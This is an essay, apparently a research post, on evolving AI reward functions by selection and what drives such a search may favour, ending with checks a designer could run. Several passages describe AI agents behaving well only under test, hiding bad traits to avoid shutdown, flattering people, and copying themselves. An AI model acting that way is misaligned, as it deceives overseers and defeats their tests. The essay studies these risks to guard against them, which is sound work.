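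| Local copying with visible tags | In-group favoritism | Hammond and Axelrod's grid (tested); evolved reward functions (inferred) | Movement plus memory of individuals (tested); the same change for learned drives (inferred) |
| Contests in which groups take each other's places | Generosity to insiders with hostility to outsiders | Choi and Bowles's wars (tested); evolved reward functions (inferred) | Group scores without any means of harming other groups (inferred) |

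Some of these changes would also remove things the designer wants. On the grid, scattering the offspring broke up the patches of favoritism, but cooperation also disappeared unless agents could remember one another.

Small populations are a particular risk in a search over drives. Testing each candidate reward function means training a learner with it for a whole simulated life, so a developer working with large models could probably test only a few dozen at a time. Wang and colleagues used 50 agents. Pilgrim and colleagues used 20 and drew the parent of every new agent in their markets from the five most profitable survivors. Their agents had no way to attack one another. If they had been able to attack and had reproduced in proportion to their scores, an attack would have benefited the attacker only if the victim lost more than 19 times as much as the attacker did. With a cutoff after fifth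 place, the agent in sixth place might have needed to hurt only one rival to reproduce.

Agents could come to recognize each other's ancestry even if no one adds tags, because copies of the same parent tend to share habits of wording or movement.

### Blind selection and breeding

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a much broader argument that does not depend on a laboratory search. Companies copy AI designs that succeed and drop those that fail. AI systems therefore vary, pass on their features and spread at different rates, the three conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

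Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it spreads at others' expense, whatever its motives. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts as selfish an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This definition is so broad that even if Hendrycks is right about selfishness, we still would not know whether selection favors AI systems with hostile or domineering drives.

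He expects kin selection to make AI systems favor each other over people. He states the mathematical condition backwards, since kin selection requires relatedness to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, but correcting this doesn't help his opponents' case. People carry none of the inherited material that an outer loop passes on, so a tendency to help people cannot spread by helping copies of itself.

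Such a search probably wouldn't directly favor hurting people. People don't take up places in the next generation of agents, so an agent that harms a person doesn't free a place for its own copies. Unless harming people raises the score in some other way, selection should leave agents indifferent to them. The danger is that a drive that evolved among agents may also apply to people. If an agent finds it rewarding when the players around it do badly, and its reward function doesn't distinguish people from players, it may also find a person's failure rewarding.

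In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accuse him of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Animal breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but blind selection, without a breeder, is the kind that tends to produce selfishness. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many puppies they have, yet people bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and often killed those that attacked humans. Boudry and Friederich expect developers, customers and regulators to select AI systems in a similar way. They point out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because unsafe airlines lose customers and face lawsuits.

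An outer loop that searches for drives is breeding by their definition, since the designer writes the score and controls all reproduction. But the designers of the robots that evolved to hide food from competitors had the same control, and nobody rewarded the robots for hiding it. A dog breeder who wants gentle dogs breeds from the ones that treat people gently. When a designer instead scores agents on how well they do against each other, the other agents' behavior partly determines which ones reproduce.

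Boudry and Friederich mention pit bull terriers, which breeders selected for aggression, and warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Scoring agents by their success against rivals is more like breeding fighting dogs than companions, even if the designer hopes for companions. They also note that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes, and that some of the resulting potatoes were poisonous. An evolved reward function could likewise have an effect that nobody selected for or noticed.

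The two sides disagree most sharply about deception. Hendrycks argues that in a large population of AI systems, the few that can hide their bad traits are less likely to be shut down, so hiding becomes more common. He compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars changed how their engines ran during emissions tests. Boudry and Friederich find the argument nearly circular, because a system that conceals selfish motives must already have them. They add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively.

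The organisms in Ofria's laboratory weaken the first of these replies, because they had no motives, selfish or otherwise, and still evolved to behave differently during the test. They give more support to the second, since Ofria noticed the difference and eventually stopped it. He could do so because copying speed is easy to measure outside the test, whereas a designer has no comparable measure of whether an agent cares about people.

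### The exchange of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, have since joined the dispute. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry accepts the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and writes that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction", but he thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest.

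Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this is not yet a result of evolution. Their more important point for a search over drives is that breeding can also go wrong. As evolving systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behavior, and behavioral tests easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

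A dangerous agent can easily pass a test by chance. An agent that does something terrible once in 1,000 encounters on average, independently of what happened before, has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test encounters without doing it. If the search produces 20 such agents, about seven will pass. This assumes that the failures are random. An agent that fails only in situations the test doesn't include will pass every time.

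According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under absolute and centralized human control. That would prevent the ecosystem scenario, but it would do little to make a laboratory search safer, because the designer already fully controls reproduction there and can still choose a score that favors the wrong drives.

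### Who counts as part of the group

A designer could partly address these problems by scoring groups instead of individuals. The robots evolved useful signals when they were scored as groups or were highly related, and agents with Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks solved both apple games without anyone writing a social drive by hand. These results show that selection doesn't always make agents selfish.

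But a group score leaves out everyone outside the group. Suppose an action gains a group of agents 10 points and harms a person outside it by the equivalent of 100 points. If the score ignores the person, selection favors this action as strongly as a harmless one worth 10 points. If the designer adds the person's welfare to the score with a weight of w, the action lowers the score only if w exceeds 0.1. Selection would still favor the action at a weight of 0.05, which might look like a reasonable compromise between usefulness and concern for people.

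Someone would also have to measure the person's welfare, and agents can evolve to raise the measurement instead of the welfare itself. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues note that training language models to win human approval made them flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

Hendrycks doubts that humans would stay in the group. He expects groups made up only of AI systems to outperform mixed ones once humans no longer contribute, and he expects those groups to be generous to their own members and hostile to outsiders. This prediction depends on AI systems choosing their own groups. In a designed search, the program assigns agents to groups, so a designer can put a person in every group and let the agents reproduce only if that person does well.

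The main obstacle to putting a real person in each colony of the robot experiment is time. A single run has 100 colonies and 500 generations, with ten minutes of trials per colony in each generation, so it would take 500,000 minutes, or more than four years of full-time work. Capable learners would take even longer, because they would need to live much longer than ten minutes.

Designers would therefore have to use simulated people for most of the search, and agents might evolve to care about features that only the simulated people have. Ethnocentric agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid made this kind of error when they refused to help a sibling whose color had mutated. An agent that evolved to help anything that moves or talks like its simulated people might fail to recognize a real person, or might prefer a machine that imitates the simulated people more closely. No study has tested this.

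### Simple agents and capable learners

It is harder to assess the objection that we can learn little about an advanced AI system from a robot with 30 connection weights. The robot cannot predict what others will do or understand what its designer wants. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry worries more generally that people project their own understanding as evolved creatures onto digital systems that do not yet exist. He wants more input from the sciences that study what it means to have goals.

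This is a strong objection to predicting an AI system's motives from robots, but a weaker one to calculating which behaviors selection favors. Whether an attack helps an agent reproduce depends on how much it harms the attacker, how much it harms the victim and how many rivals there are. Intelligence is not a separate factor in that calculation, but it changes which actions are available. A capable agent may find ways to hurt a rival with less harm to itself, or more convincing ways to look honest, but it may also be better at spotting cheats and at seeing when cooperation is worthwhile. The studies do not show which of these changes would matter more.

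Low intelligence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, points out that robots only as intelligent as animals could do considerable harm with their bodies, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

A search fits a reward function to the learner it runs with, as it did when it gave the simulated bird a strong drive for novelty. This raises another problem for a developer who saves computing time by evolving drives in small learners and then installing them in a large, more capable one. The large learner could satisfy the same drives in ways that the small ones never found, and the search would not have selected against those ways.

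Byrnes wants to build human-like social drives into AI systems, but he expects that a system whose reward function came from an evolution-like outer search loop would probably not end up with them.

Social drives are hard to build partly because they have to refer to other people's feelings. Byrnes proposes that people briefly and involuntarily simulate what someone else is feeling, which triggers a feeling of their own. But a newborn's brain has no concept of another person's disappointment. It learns such concepts during life, so the innate part of the mechanism has to respond to things that can't be specified in advance. Wang and colleagues' networks didn't have this problem because the program gave them the other players' exact rewards. Their success therefore shows that a search can find useful weights for other agents' rewards when those rewards are supplied, but the search didn't have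 to find the part that Byrnes considers hard.

His account also suggests that compassion and cruelty might be close together in such a search. As he describes them, sympathy and schadenfreude differ mainly in sign. In the apple games, a mutation changed a weight by 0.1, so two mutations could turn a weight of +0.1 into −0.1.

One advantage of Byrnes's alternative, reverse-engineering human social instincts, is that a person rather than a search decides the sign of each drive. He presents it as probably useful and does not claim to have a complete plan. It requires a detailed understanding of the brain that nobody has yet, and a designer can still leave people out by mistake. The agents in Abrantes and colleagues' study, whose hand-written reward gave strangers zero weight, killed strangers for food.

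### Good behavior and the drive behind it

Even if a search produced agents that help people in every test, the designer would not know why they help. Suppose that of 100 reward functions, 80 make agents openly selfish, ten make them care about people, and ten make them behave well only in situations like the tests. The designer would discard the 80, and agents with any of the other 20 would pass the tests, though only half of them would care about people.

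Further selection could make this worse. If the program also scores agents outside the tests, and the caring agents score 5% less there because they give up more for others, they will become slightly less common each generation. After 14 generations, the agents that behave well only in tests will outnumber them two to one, and the designer would see no change in the test results.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) sets this problem aside. Its model gives each AI lineage a heritable probability of acting in an aligned or a self-directed way and tracks which lineages spread. The model defines alignment by behavior and its effect on reproduction, without considering the systems' internal objectives. That is reasonable for predicting how common helpful behavior becomes, but a designer of drives needs to know what an agent will do when circumstances change.

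Agents with different drives behave differently, but a designer has to observe them in the right situations to see it. For example, all the agents in the next table would help a member of their own group who could return the favor. The table's entries follow from the definitions of the drives, not from experiments.

| Why the agent helps | Nobody can return the favor | The recipient is an outsider | Help begins to harm the recipient |
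|---|---|---|---|
| It values everyone's welfare | Helps | Helps | Stops |
| It values its own group's welfare | Helps | Refuses | Stops |
| It values what it gets in return | Refuses | Helps if it expects a return | Continues if the returns continue |
| It wrongly believes that helping pays | Helps | Helps | Continues |

An agent of the last kind would pass the first two tests. Kaznatcheev and colleagues evolved similar agents, which cooperated because of a false belief about the payoffs. Someone who tested only for generosity toward strangers might easily mistake such an agent for a caring one.

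### Checks a designer could run

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is hard to use without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine a model and the whole system around it. A search over drives also needs thresholds, and the designer should set them before seeing any results. The studies suggest five checks, though nobody has tried all five on one system.

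Before starting, the designer can list every action that lets one agent lower another's score, and divide the harm by the attacker's own loss. If agents reproduce in proportion to their scores, any ratio above N − 1 is a warning, where N is the number of agents competing for the same places. In the apple games, the ratio for fines was 50 and the limit was 49. Cutting the fine from 50 points to 10 would have brought the ratio far below the limit, but it might also have made fines useless against free riders.

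A more thorough change is to score every candidate with the same set of partners, which never reproduce. Hurting a partner then doesn't weaken any of the candidate's competitors. The candidate may still rob the partner, so the partners' results must also count toward its score. To find out whether the ranking caused any harm, the designer can run the search with and without this change and compare how often agents accept a loss to hurt others.

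Absolute scores do not prevent every unwanted trait. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though agents went bankrupt at a fixed limit. Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and token use across all their agents, so selection for shorter answers also selected for wrong ones. If attending to people takes effort, charging agents for effort could likewise make them less attentive.

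The evolved agents should meet strangers that played no part in the search, including some that cannot repay help or retaliate. Each agent needs at least two choices: whether to give up a little to help the stranger, and whether to give up a little to harm it. An ethnocentric agent will refuse both, while an agent with a spiteful preference will refuse to help but choose to harm. If the test offers only the chance to help, the two agents will look the same.

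Strangers' resemblance to an agent's own group should vary independently of their ability to repay help. If the agent helps a stranger that looks like its group but can't repay it, and refuses one that looks different but can, appearance probably matters more to it than repayment.

**Signal reliability.** The designer of a simulation knows the true state of the world and can compare it with what agents communicate. Mitri and colleagues' measure of information works for lights, and a count of true and false claims would work for language. Neither is enough by itself, because the information measure gives helpful and misleading lights the same score, and the count would miss an agent that hides a hazard by never mentioning it.

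It therefore helps to rerun the evolved agents with their signals blocked. If the receivers do better without the signals, the signals were harming them, as the blue lights seem to have done among unrelated robots. The comparison should include situations where the sender would lose something by being honest, because agents with nothing to lose can be honest whatever their drives. The designer can also catch omissions by counting how often agents that find a hazard warn the others.

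A designer can test an evolved reward function directly, without waiting for a learner to act on it. The designer raises one other agent's reward by a point, holds everything else constant and records whether the intrinsic reward goes up or down. One such test is not enough. In the invented Harvest example, a designer who tried only small numbers would wrongly conclude that the agent's intrinsic reward always rises when others do well.

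Rewards or instructions in plain language are easier to inspect, but readers can still miss their consequences. In the market that charged for tokens, some of the evolved prompts included instructions such as "silence is mandatory" or "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". A reader could easily predict that these agents would write less. But the agents also gave mostly wrong answers, even though none of the fragments that Pilgrim and colleagues quote calls for them.

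**Varied games.** Finally, the designer should use games with different rules. In the effort game, the same search produced altruism when the agents' efforts helped each other and spite when their efforts interfered, so evolving drives in one game reveals little about what the same method would produce in another. The tests should include both kinds of game, along with the situations in the table of drives. The designer should also pair the evolved reward function with new learners, including some more capable than those in the search, to find out how much of the good behavior depended on what the original learners had inherited or failed to discover.

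If a designer discards the agents that fail a test and continues from the rest, the test becomes part of the score, and later generations can adapt to it as Ofria's organisms adapted to his fixed numbers. The designer therefore has to keep some of the games and strangers out of the search. Once the designer has used their results to choose parents, the next check needs new ones.
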